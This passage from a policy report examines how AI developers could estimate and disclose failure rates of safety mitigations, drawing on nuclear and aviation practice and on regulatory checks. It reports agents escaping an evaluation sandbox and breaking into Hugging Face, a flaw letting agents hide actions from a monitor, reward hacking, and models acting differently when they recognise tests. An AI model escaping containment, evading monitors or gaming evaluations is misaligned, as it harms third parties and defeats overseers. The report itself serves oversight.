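The hourly bands apply to the invented classifier that misses 2% of harmful requests, because it receives 1,000 such requests a month. Its 20 misses a month come to about 0.03 an hour, nearly 3,000 times the limit for level 1, although its 2% miss rate would reach level 1 if the hourly bands did not apply. If only the one miss in 2,000 that is serious counts as dangerous, the rate is about 1 in 73,000 an hour, still slightly too high. A regulator who borrowed these bands for AI would first have to decide what counts as a demand and as a dangerous failure.

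The bands are also only part of the standard. They suit random hardware failures, whose rate engineers can calculate. For software mistakes, the standard prescribes design and checking methods that become stricter at higher levels, much as in aviation.

### The software at Sizewell B

British nuclear regulators had to consider a failure probability for software at Sizewell B, a reactor on the east coast of England that began operating in 1995. Its primary protection system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency, relies on software. The original claim was that this system would fail no more than once in 10,000 demands.

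The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate doubted that anyone could justify such a low figure for such a complex program. It wanted evidence that the developers had worked to a very high standard, and an independent examination of the finished product. Teams that had not built the program analysed the code mathematically, checked that the version running on the computers matched what the programmers had written, and tested the system with simulated emergencies. These checks gave inspectors reasons for confidence, but there was no formula for converting the results into a probability.

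The final safety case relied on a weaker claim of one failure in 1,000 demands, which testers could support with a tenth as many failure-free trials as the original claim required. The weaker claim was acceptable because the plant also had a simpler protection system without software, which covered the more frequent faults. Suppose such a fault occurs once a year and the second system also fails once in 1,000 demands. If the two systems fail independently, both would fail on the same fault about once in a million years. Under the original claim, this would happen about once in ten million years.

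AI developers could use the same approach. If a classifier's claimed miss rate is too low to demonstrate, the developer can claim a higher rate and add a mitigation that fails for different reasons.

### What made the numbers useful?

Reactor parts fail much more often than reactor cores melt, so operators can measure the parts' reliability directly. If a type of pump fails to start three times in 1,000 attempts, analysts can put that rate into the fault tree of every plant that uses the pump. American operators must report specified failures to the NRC, including many that harm nobody. Without that duty, analysts would have had to rely on the failures companies chose to disclose.

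Independent review mattered because the people making the estimates had an interest in the answer. Wellock traces the 1975 study's troubles to the Atomic Energy Commission's role in promoting nuclear power, and to officials who hoped the numbers would prove reactors safe. Koessler and colleagues expect a similar problem in AI, where a numerical limit on risk could give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates.

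Using the numbers to rank weaknesses also made errors in them matter less. Suppose analysts estimate that three kinds of accident occur 6, 3 and 1 times in 100,000 years. If bad data made all three estimates five times too low, the total would also be five times too low, but engineers would still be right to work on the first kind first. The ranking can be wrong if some estimates are further off than others. If earthquakes cause the third kind of accident and analysts underestimated only its probability, by a factor of 20, engineers should work on it first.

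Analysts can also recalculate the risk when something breaks. The Union of Concerned Scientists gives the example of an emergency pump found to have been broken for six months. Analysts set its chance of working to zero and calculate how much the risk of core damage rose. An AI developer whose monitor had been offline for a week could do the same with its own fault tree. The result would help a regulator decide how seriously to treat the incident.

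### How far does the comparison hold for AI?

AI developers have far more data than reactor operators on some kinds of failure. A classifier that receives 1,000 harmful requests a month has to act more often in that month than a reactor's shutdown system is likely to in its lifetime. Developers can therefore measure miss rates on known kinds of request much faster than nuclear engineers could measure the reliability of a shutdown system.

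AI developers have less evidence about catastrophes than Rasmussen's team had in 1975. Ten developers operating three frontier systems each would need almost seven years to accumulate 200 system-years, and by then they would probably have replaced all of those systems. A pump's record stays useful for decades because the next pump is much the same, whereas a new model may have capabilities that its predecessor lacked. Aviation engineers also change software, but they assess each change and repeat the affected tests before an aircraft flies with it. Doing the same for a classifier that changes every few weeks would require mostly automated tests.

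Attackers are a greater difficulty, because the nuclear and aviation figures largely leave them out. The 1975 study did not estimate the risk of sabotage, and the one-in-a-billion target covers failures of aircraft systems, not hijackings. The NRC specifies the attackers a nuclear plant must withstand, including their numbers, weapons and possible inside help, and stages mock attacks to test the defences. This resembles testing a mitigation against a stated threat model, and doesn't require an estimate of how likely an attack is.

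In 2024, Koessler and colleagues recommended a similarly limited role for numbers in AI because they considered estimates of AI risk too unreliable to be the only basis for deciding whether a company should release a model. They suggested using risk limits mainly to help set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer must add protections. They compared this to how American nuclear regulators use numerical limits to determine which safety measures are adequate. If estimates improve, the limits could be used more directly in release decisions.

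Developers could start ranking weaknesses before they have a trustworthy estimate of the total failure probability. But their rankings would go out of date faster than those of nuclear engineers. Reinforcing one wall against earthquakes doesn't put the other walls at greater risk, but an attacker who can no longer get past a classifier may try to steal the model's weights instead. Developers would therefore have to revise their rankings after each major repair as well as after each new model.

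## How could a regulator check the estimates?

A regulator can check a failure estimate only if the developer states it precisely enough for a test to contradict it. For example, if a developer claimed "our classifier stops 99% of attacks" and outside testers got through 5% of the time, the developer could reply, perhaps correctly, that the testers had used unusual attacks, spent too long on them, or tested last month's version.

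### What a checkable report contains

A report can prevent most such disputes by stating seven things. The table lists them for an invented classifier and compares them with the five steps in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, where Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) introduces its template for evaluating mitigations against misuse.

| What the report states | Example | Where it appears in AISI's outline |
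|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | At most 1% of attacks draw an answer with half the detail of an unprotected model's | Step 1, as a requirement without a number |
| Version | The model, classifier and blocking threshold in use on 3 March | Partly in step 2, which lists the planned mitigations |
| Threat model | A person without scientific training who has a paid account and 40 hours | Step 1 |
| Test budget | 3,000 attacks by 20 testers in 800 hours | Not mentioned |
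| Confidence bound | 20 successes, so a 95% upper bound just under 1% | Not mentioned |
| Assumptions | Attacks are independent, and graders overlook few successes | Step 1 |
| Event that voids the estimate | The developer retrains the classifier, or someone publishes a universal jailbreak | Partly in step 4, a plan for regular reassessment |

The remaining steps, documenting the evidence and deciding whether it is sufficient, lead to a judgement rather than a failure rate. In step 1, for example, a developer turns a ban on malicious cyberattacks into a requirement that its mitigations "must prevent" them. If this requirement is read literally, a single successful attack breaks it. By December 2025, AISI had got past the safeguards of every system it had tested. A regulator needs to know how often the mitigation may fail before the claim counts as false.

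Some developers offer the same model with different mitigations on different platforms, so GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends assessing each major configuration separately. It also recommends shared benchmarks, with results for each category of biological risk and the false-alarm rate on harmless requests. Developers would report how easily testers got past the mitigations. They would also report how well the model performed afterwards, because some attacks leave it giving confused or incomplete answers.

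The event that voids an estimate should be something an outsider can observe. A phrase such as "if the threat environment changes materially" leaves the developer to decide when its own estimate has expired. AISI lists new agent frameworks and newly discovered ways to circumvent mitigations among the reasons for retesting a model. A developer could learn of these through a permanent bounty programme, which AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* suggests as a source of continuous evidence.

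### Repeating the tests and writing new ones

The easiest check is to rerun the developer's own attacks on the same version of the system. This can reveal arithmetic mistakes, misconfigured software and successful attacks missing from the count. It also shows whether the regulator's staff grade answers the same way the developer did.

But a rerun can't show whether the developer has fitted the mitigation to the test. If engineers fix every weakness that 3,000 attacks exposed and then run the same attacks again, almost none will succeed, though an attacker who tries something different may succeed as often as before. The regulator therefore also needs attacks the developer has never seen. As the Frontier Model Forum notes, outside assessors who choose their own methods can show whether a safety conclusion holds up under a different evaluation strategy.

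Each set of unseen attacks works only once, because the model usually runs on the developer's servers, where the developer can record the attacks and train on them. A regulator would have to keep writing new sets, and would need to make them about equally difficult if it wanted to compare results over time.

### Twelve failures in 500 tests

Imagine that a developer states a failure probability of 1% and the regulator runs 500 fresh, independent attacks. It expects 5 to succeed, but 12 do. If the claim is true, the chance of 12 or more successes is

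1 − Σ C(500, *k*) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99⁵⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.005

where the sum runs from *k* = 0 to 11 and C(500, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attacks from 500. The result, about 0.5%, is low enough to reject the claim for this kind of attack. It isn't the probability that the developer is right. The regulator's own estimate is 2.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2% to 4.2%.

The conclusion depends on what the developer meant by 1%. If 1% was an upper bound, the test contradicts it. If it was a measurement, from 5 successes in 500 of the developer's own attacks, chance could have affected both results. If both teams were measuring the same true rate, the regulator would get at least this large a share of the 17 total successes about 7% of the time. In that case the regulator has reason to test further, but not to accuse the developer of a false report.

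A regulator should also decide in advance how many successful attacks will lead it to reject a claimed failure rate. Suppose the claimed rate is 1%, and the regulator runs 500 attacks and rejects the claim if ten or more succeed. It would wrongly reject a true claim about 3% of the time. It would detect a true rate of 3% about 93% of the time, but a true rate of 2% only about 54% of the time. To detect a doubling reliably, it would need around 2,000 attacks. If it then rejected the claim at 29 or more successes, it would detect a true rate of 2% about 97% of the time, with about the same risk of rejecting a true claim.

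Unlikely results also turn up by chance when a regulator checks many claims. If 100 developers all correctly stated that 1% of attacks succeed, and the regulator tested each with 500 attacks, there would be about a 41% chance of 12 or more successes against at least one developer. Testing that developer again would usually show whether the first result was due to chance.

The regulator should next look for the cause by rerunning the developer's original attacks. If they still succeed 1% of the time, the fresh attacks are probably harder, or the developer has fitted its classifier to the old set. If they now succeed 2.4% of the time too, the version, the threshold or the grading has probably changed. The regulator should also check whether the 12 successes were variations on one idea. If they were, it has found a single weakness, and the calculation above overstates the evidence.

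### Unannounced tests

The tests described so far could all be scheduled in advance, and a developer that knows the date can lower its blocking threshold or assign more reviewers that week. To measure normal performance, a regulator's staff could open ordinary accounts without warning, send requests known to be harmful, and record which ones the classifier blocked and how soon anyone suspended the account. This would test the people who respond to alerts as well as the software.

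If 2 of 100 requests got through in an announced test and 10 of 100 comparable requests got through in an unannounced one, chance alone would make the unannounced figure higher by at least that much only about 2% of the time. The unannounced figure would be the better guide to how well the public is protected.

Unannounced tests inside a company are harder to arrange. To test a monitor that watches internal agents, somebody must place staged misconduct in the company's records, so at least a few employees have to know, though they could keep the dates from the team that runs the monitor. Outside testers also need permission, because probing for harmful answers breaches developers' usage policies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that this leaves some researchers afraid to report what they find.

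### Scoring earlier predictions

A regulator can also check a developer's judgement by comparing its past forecasts with what happened. If a developer gave 90% confidence to each of 20 independent forecasts, about 18 should have come true. If only 14 did, the developer was probably overconfident, since a well-calibrated forecaster would get 14 or fewer right only about 1% of the time.

The Brier score summarizes such a record as the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The developer in the example scores 0.25 but would have scored 0.21 if it had stated 70% each time, so exaggerating made its score worse. A developer that cares more about permission to release a model than about its score may still exaggerate.

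Scoring works only for events that happen fairly often. If a developer puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, a decade without one neither supports nor refutes the estimate. Regulators could instead ask for forecasts that can be checked within a few months, such as the failure rate the next test will find or the number of hours an outside team will need to find a universal jailbreak. Repeated bad forecasts would be a reason to distrust the developer's catastrophe estimate, though good ones wouldn't prove it right.

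### What incidents reveal

Field data can test an estimate in conditions that no laboratory reproduces. The hypothetical classifier from the start of the report should miss about 20 harmful requests a month. If investigators confirm 35 misses in one month, the miss rate or the volume of harmful traffic is higher than the developer thought. But if they confirm only three, the estimate may still be right or too low, because most misses leave no trace. Confirmed misses give only a minimum for the true number, and developers that search harder will tend to look worse because they find more of them.

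A regulator can roughly estimate how many failures nobody has seen by comparing reports from two separate sources. Suppose a monitor finds 30 misuse cases in a month, outside researchers find 20, and 12 cases appear on both lists. The researchers found 12 of the monitor's 30 cases, or 40%. If they also found 40% of all cases, the total is 20/0.4, or 50. The two lists contain 38 different cases, so about 12 remain unseen. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the size of animal populations. The estimate is too low when both sources notice the same obvious cases, which is likely with misuse reports.

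Many outside findings never reach a regulator. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, and their bounty programmes for chemical and biological risks bar participants from publishing their findings without consent. Anthropic's separate programme for cyber jailbreaks is more open. Developers usually grade the severity of reports themselves, often by criteria they don't publish. When Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI in October 2025, he received only an automated reply.

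Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse, modelled on one that has handled software flaws since 1988. It would collect and grade reports of jailbreaks, and publish how often jailbreaks occur and how long developers take to fix them. These figures would come from a source other than the developer, but they would still depend on how many people looked for jailbreaks, so a popular model could appear weaker than an obscure one.

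Near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, are more common than disasters, so they give a regulator more data for checking estimates. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts them as incidents and lists evaluating mitigations among the uses of incident reports. Even two near misses can be strong evidence against a very confident claim. If a developer claimed an average of at most one containment failure in ten years, and the claim were true, the chance of two unrelated failures within two months would be about one in 7,000.

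Incident counts are less useful without a denominator. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which large developers' agents did things their users did not want, escaped from a test environment or fabricated results. The count shows that the problem has occurred repeatedly, but to calculate a rate, a regulator would also need the number of agent runs and a rough estimate of how many cases METR never heard about.

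Using a model inside the company can reveal failures before the public is exposed to them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed in ways the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. A failure estimate based on the earlier tests would have left out these cases.

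### The Hugging Face breach

During an evaluation of cyber capabilities in July 2026, OpenAI switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity. It assumed that an isolated environment would keep its agents off the internet, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI had evidence against the assumption weeks before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), citing OpenAI's technical report, says that an internal team had seen agents reach the internet without permission about a month before an alert on 27 June. Staff investigated that alert and decided that the evaluation could continue. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. If OpenAI had been required to report near misses, a regulator could have questioned the containment estimate before the breach.

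The incident also shows how one event can defeat several mitigations. The agents gained access to credentials for a tool OpenAI used to monitor its own security, so a calculation that treated containment and monitoring as independent would have been too optimistic. OpenAI also found that its training may have contributed to the incident, since models sometimes received rewards after exploiting flaws in their environment. Further training can therefore make an old containment estimate obsolete even if the sandbox hasn't changed.

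OpenAI asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to investigate. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That excluded the June alert and the earlier observations. An investigator with legal powers could have followed the evidence back to those earlier events.

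### What did the reporting rules miss?

California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but the European rules do not require an independent investigation or oblige developers to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry. GovAI points out that the public has learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that agents broke into and the developers' own announcements.

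*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why the state laws fit the case so badly. California, New York and Illinois use the same four categories to define a reportable "critical safety incident". Three require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth requires that a model deceive its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Investigators may need months to establish those facts, and the report is supposed to help them do so.

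Even when these laws require a report, they require little more than the date and a short summary. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the policy research institute IAPS, concludes that the laws are unlikely to compel answers to policymakers' questions about the breach. A regulator would learn from a summary that containment failed, but not how many earlier runs had ended safely or what the developer had assumed.

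GovAI makes seven recommendations. Developers would have to report near misses, along with incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Independent investigators would examine serious cases. Rules would specify which data developers must preserve, and identifying agents more reliably would help investigators trace an attack to its source. GovAI also suggests testing legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. Developers would have to plan repairs, and someone would check that they made the repairs and shared the lessons.

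The rules on near misses and preserved data are probably the most useful for checking failure estimates. Together they could give a regulator the number of failures and the number of runs, as long as they also require developers to keep records of uneventful runs.

### When a model recognises the test

Testing an agent relies on it behaving much as it does in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses the problem of models that recognise evaluations. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, this ability grows with each generation of models. A powerful model may notice made-up data or inconsistent tool replies, even in a simulation built from real conversations.

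Models can behave worse in a test than in real use, even when they mention being evaluated. In a study published on 3 November, two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, compared how six models behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings and in similar situations from records of real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

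A model's belief about the test's purpose seems to have mattered more than recognising that it was being tested. Models succeeded in 61.3% of the runs in which they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of those in which they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warning for a trick. The researchers caution that they could match tests to real cases only approximately, and six models are a small sample. Still, the result means that a regulator can't correct for recognition simply by assuming that models behave worse in real use than in tests.

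AISI faced the same difficulty when it tested GPT-6 Astra before release. In simulations with the classifiers switched off, Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. AISI says the main limitation is that Astra may have known it was in a simulation (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). AISI thinks Astra might attempt such attacks in real use, but the 29.2% is not an estimate of how often it would.

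A regulator could partly adjust for models recognizing tests by separating the runs in which a model mentions a test from the rest. For example, an agent might try to escape in 1% of the runs in which it mentions a test and 5% of the others. If it mentions a test in 80% of evaluation runs, the measured rate is 1.8% (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5%). If it mentions one in 10% of real runs, the expected rate in use is 4.6% (0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 5%), over two and a half times the measured rate.

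This adjustment works only if recognising a test causes the difference and models write down that they have recognised it. The second condition is becoming less likely to hold. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening. If models' written reasoning becomes less informative, regulators will find it harder to tell which runs a model recognised as tests, and a monitor's miss rate measured on an older model may understate the rate for a new one.

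Test recognition is a smaller problem for some mitigations. A classifier that only scores text does not plan, so it probably gives a request the same score in a test as in real traffic. Recognition mainly affects estimates that depend on the protected model's behavior, such as how often it refuses a request or tries to leave a sandbox.

### Who could do the checking?

Government institutes, evaluators who work inside a developer's offices, and outside auditors could carry out these checks. They differ in what they can see and in what happens if the developer refuses a request.

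| Who checks | Access | Independence | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Models before release, if the developer agrees | Part of government | None |
| European Commission | Documents, information and the model itself | Public authority, which may appoint independent experts | Binding powers and fines |
| Evaluators embedded at OpenAI | Internal code, model versions, training data, monitoring systems and staff, as each assessment requires | Outside organisations that OpenAI chose; OpenAI may request redactions | Agreement with OpenAI |
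| Outside auditors | Whatever the terms of the audit allow | Depends on who chooses and pays them | State law in Illinois; voluntary under the White House accord |

AISI has the technical skill to run all the tests described here. *UK AISI early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists the access AISI needs: a version of the model without refusal training, the ability to switch mitigations on and off, fine-tuning access, and regular discussions with the developer's engineers. With this access, testers can measure how much each mitigation contributes.

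But Britain can't insist on any of it. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI* describes reports that AISI would not receive the models OpenAI and Anthropic launched on 22 September 2026, because the White House wanted American authorities to test them first. AISI had tested Astra before its release, so the institute's access can apparently change within weeks for reasons unrelated to safety. Government testers also need reliable containment. AISI has disclosed that during its own testing, an AI system did not behave as intended.

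The European Commission is the only body in the table that could compel a developer to take part in a test like the 500 attacks, but it may not have enough skilled testers to use that power.

Evaluators embedded in a company can see the most. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a pilot from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. Someone outside the company would have had little chance of discovering the flaw, and a miss rate measured on the actions the monitor received would not have reflected it.

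The terms of the pilot limited what others could learn from it. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary that OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators had no right to disclose what it removed. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, so for a regulator the fixes are much like planned mitigations.

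In November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting oversight and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any such attempt. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it.

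Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception. This comes close to checking whether OpenAI's measurements can support any estimate. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The criticism seems fair, although the terms are clearly better than those of the summer pilot.

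OpenAI presents these assessments as part of its commitments under the White House accord of September 2026. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Six technology companies signed it, but it is voluntary, so a company that dismissed its auditor would violate the accord but not the law.

Illinois has written outside audits into law through SB 315, one of the state laws that Singer, Ziosi and colleagues trace to California's SB 53. Two Californian bills from 2025 dealt with auditors. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify developers, and AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with a state agency and given the public a way to report their misconduct. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the proposed federal FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers,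 roughly five companies, to retain a licensed verification organisation for ongoing assessment.

A licence or register can exclude incompetent auditors, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest when a developer chooses and pays its own auditor. A regulator could reduce that conflict by assigning auditors to developers or by paying the auditors from a levy on the industry.

The scope of an audit matters just as much, because an auditor can check the estimate only if the audit's terms include the failure rate and give the auditor the right to choose new attacks. An auditor who checks only whether a developer followed its own safety framework might confirm that the company tested its classifier on schedule, kept the records and obtained the right signatures. The auditor could then give the company a clean report even if the classifier would have failed in 12 of 500 new tests, because nobody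 had asked for those tests.

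## Should developers have to disclose the estimates?

Outside testers can check a failure estimate only if the developer has made one, and no law yet requires developers to do so. Supporters of a duty to disclose argue that regulators need the figures to judge residual risk. Critics doubt that the figures would mean much and worry that reporting them could help attackers or discourage testing. The strength of some of these objections depends on exactly what developers would have to report.

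### The case for a duty

Two developers might both report that they screen biology requests with a classifier and suspend users who misuse the model, even if one system fails against 0.5% of attempts and the other against 10%. In the earlier example of 50 groups a year, the model would add expected damage of $20 million a year with the better system and $400 million with the worse one. A regulator who had only the descriptions would have no reason to treat the developers differently.

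Developers are unlikely to volunteer these estimates, partly because outside tests can prove a number wrong but can't disprove a claim that a mitigation is "robust". Kolt and colleagues expect developers to hold back unless they know that their competitors will face the same business risks. A disclosure duty that covers every large developer would give them that assurance.

Disclosure would also give developers more reason to measure, since a company that must state its monitor's miss rate has to measure it first. Kolt and colleagues think mandatory reporting could stop developers from speeding up at the expense of safety, because outside scrutiny would push less cautious companies to invest more in safety. This is a prediction, and they offer no data from AI. The nuclear record gives it some support, since later risk studies relied on failures that operators had to report.

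Finally, estimating residual risk takes knowledge from both developers and governments. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies understand their models' capabilities and use, while governments have intelligence on malicious actors and society's vulnerabilities. If a developer reports only that the risk is "low", officials can't replace the developer's guess about the number of attackers with a better one.

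### What do Russell and Tegmark propose?

The best-known demands for numbers concern the risk of losing control of an AI system, which is much broader than the failure rate of a mitigation. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wants companies to prove that they can reduce this risk to one in 100 million a year. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) quotes his objection that companies instead admit to risks of one in ten, one in five or even one in three, and can neither justify nor improve those numbers.

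In the interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), Russell argues that if society accepts a one-in-ten-million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year, the limit for human extinction should be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concludes that current AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous.

His starting point is a thousand times stricter than the American limit for reactor core damage, which *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) gives as one in 10,000 a year. Extinction would be so much worse than a meltdown that a very low limit is still defensible, but the exact figure is a value judgement.

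The comparison with today's risk also depends on the time period, which the interview doesn't give. It includes only executives' estimates of the chance of catastrophe, from 10% to 25%. If a 20% chance is spread evenly over 20 years, it is about 1.1% a year, or roughly a million times Russell's limit of one in 100 million. Spread over five years, it would be more than four million times the limit.

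Russell's proposal is more a condition for permission than a duty to disclose. By the rule of three, showing from experience that the risk is below one in 100 million a year would take 300 million years without a loss of control, so the proof would have to come from understanding the design. *Stuart Russell IASEAI AMA*, a set of notes on a question session, reports that companies say they don't know how to comply with any requirement on risk. Russell answers that this "wouldn't go down too well for nuclear power stations", or for medicines, buildings or aeroplanes. He would tolerate lesser harms more often, and suggests that impersonating a human might be acceptable once a month. According to the notes, quantitative risk assessment remains impossible while nobody understands how language models work. A regulator who adopted Russell's limit today would therefore have to refuse any system that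 might escape control, even if its developer was candid about the risk.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wants companies to calculate the probability that people will lose control of a superintelligent system, one that exceeds human intelligence in every respect. He calls this probability the Compton constant. The name comes from a story in which the physicist Arthur Compton supported the first nuclear test after estimating a tiny chance that it would ignite the atmosphere. Engels and colleagues, who include Tegmark, call the story apocryphal and put the estimate below 3 in 100,000. *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, News Sniffer's copy of a Guardian report, gives one in three million.

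Tegmark says in the same report that it isn't enough for companies to "feel good about it". He expects that a consensus among several companies that had calculated the constant would create the political will for global safety rules.

Engels and colleagues took a first step towards the calculation. They had language models play four games in which one model supervised another that was trying to outwit it, for example by hiding malicious code or escaping from a fictional company. They rated each model's skill in both roles on the Elo scale used in chess, and estimated how skill rises with general ability. They then considered a model 400 points more capable than its supervisor, a lead that would give a chess player an expected score of about 91%. They estimated that, even with the best choice of intermediate supervisors, oversight would succeed 9.4% of the time in the escape game and 10.0%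 in the code game. The highest estimate was 51.7%, in a game where a judge had to decide which of two debaters was right and could succeed half the time by guessing.

The researchers acknowledge that these games are much simpler than real oversight, and that they told the models to deceive instead of training them to. They also explain why a single probability may not be enough. If the chance of losing control is *p* on each occasion, and a new occasion arises after every interval τ, the time by which there is an even chance of having lost control is

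τ × ln(0.5) / ln(1 − *p*)

If *p* is 1% and there is a new occasion every month, that time is 69 months, or just under six years.

Researchers and executives disagree widely about the Compton constant. Tegmark calculated it at 90%, according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*, while Engels and colleagues note that the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers the risk negligible. A consensus among companies would narrow this range, but their agreement would be weak evidence if they all used the same method and had the same interest in a low figure.

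### Do existing frameworks imply unreasonable confidence?

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025), Collman, Rogero and Brewer ask how often a particular mitigation fails, which neither Russell nor Tegmark does. They reviewed the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published their essay but does not necessarily share their views.

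They first object to how the frameworks treat test results. Google DeepMind wrote that it would apply its mitigations to models that "pose" risks of severe harm, but it could only apply them to models it had *assessed* as posing such risks. A test can miss a dangerous ability, so its result is only a lower bound on what a model can do. None of the frameworks adequately allowed for such errors.

Collman and colleagues also object that the frameworks cover mainly the risks that staff have identified. Anthropic promised to make a compelling case that it had overlooked no substantial threat, but it left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because it did not understand such models well enough. They reply that Anthropic could justify this omission with a well-supported claim that the risk from persuasion is below some percentage, but not with a lack of understanding.

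They ask each developer to estimate the total risk it is creating, the reliability of its mitigations, the rates of false positives and false negatives in its tests, and the residual risk it would accept. They also ask it to explain how it arrived at each number. They define reliability as how much a mitigation reduces the risk of a given outcome, which isn't the same as its failure rate per attempt.

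Collman and colleagues think developers should publish estimates even when they understand their systems poorly. Their essay could be read as an argument against publishing numbers, since a failure rate of 0.5% might give false comfort when it covers only the failures somebody thought to test for. But they think an estimate should show high uncertainty where understanding is poor, and that even a rough guess is useful because a 20% chance of disaster has very different implications from a 0.2% chance. A developer could write, for example, that it estimates a 5% chance of catastrophe through pathways it has not anticipated. The purpose of publishing such a number would largely be to let critics challenge it.

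Their argument therefore counts mainly against deploying a model without such estimates, and also against presenting a measured failure rate as the total risk. But no test could contradict the 5%, and a more optimistic developer could write 0.05% on the same evidence. If a regulator set a limit on the figure, the more optimistic developer would find it easier to meet. Disclosure would still show what the developer believes, and the developer's directors would have to explain why they were going ahead.

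Collman and colleagues expect honest estimates to show high risk and unreliable mitigations, and they want developers to stop if they do. A reader who thinks the danger is much smaller could still accept their request for numbers. Developers have since revised most of the frameworks that Collman and colleagues reviewed, but Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report still states its probabilities in words.

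### Are the numbers falsely precise?

Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer who developed STPA, doubts that anyone can predict the likelihood of accidents in complex systems. She argues in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (2019) that historical failure rates are a poor guide because new systems differ from old ones and people change how they use a system. Engineers also tend to estimate how often parts will break, although many accidents happen when every part works as specified.

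Her main example is the official risk assessment for an upgrade of the Black Hawk helicopter. The assessors rated a loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable, because the helicopter had duplicate hardware and its developers had written the software rigorously. But duplicate hardware doesn't protect against design errors, and rigorous programming doesn't help if the requirements leave something out. Using STPA, Leveson's team found realistic scenarios for every failure that the assessors had dismissed as improbable.

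In another case, a navy put a vessel into service based on the official assessment and ignored an STPA analysis of its positioning system. Within two months, it collided with a nuclear submarine in a way that sounded like one of the scenarios in the ignored analysis. Leveson describes her evidence as anecdotal, and she is defending her own method. But slides hosted by AVIATE (2024), at the University of Illinois, list similar limitations, including that probabilistic risk assessment does not work for software, new technology or new designs.

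Developers can best answer Leveson's objection by claiming less. A developer could report, with 95% confidence, that at most 1% of attacks of a stated kind succeed against the current version of its system. This claim is about repeated trials and does not cover design errors that the trials could not reveal. Leveson's objection is much weaker against this claim than against a yearly probability of catastrophe, the kind of forecast she criticises.

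She suggests rating the strength of the controls on each hazard instead of its likelihood. A regulator could usefully request this rating as well. It might show, for example, that nobody suspends accounts at weekends, which a classifier's miss rate would not. However, a classifier that misses 2% of harmful requests could easily get the same rating as one that misses 10%.

### Would disclosure help attackers?

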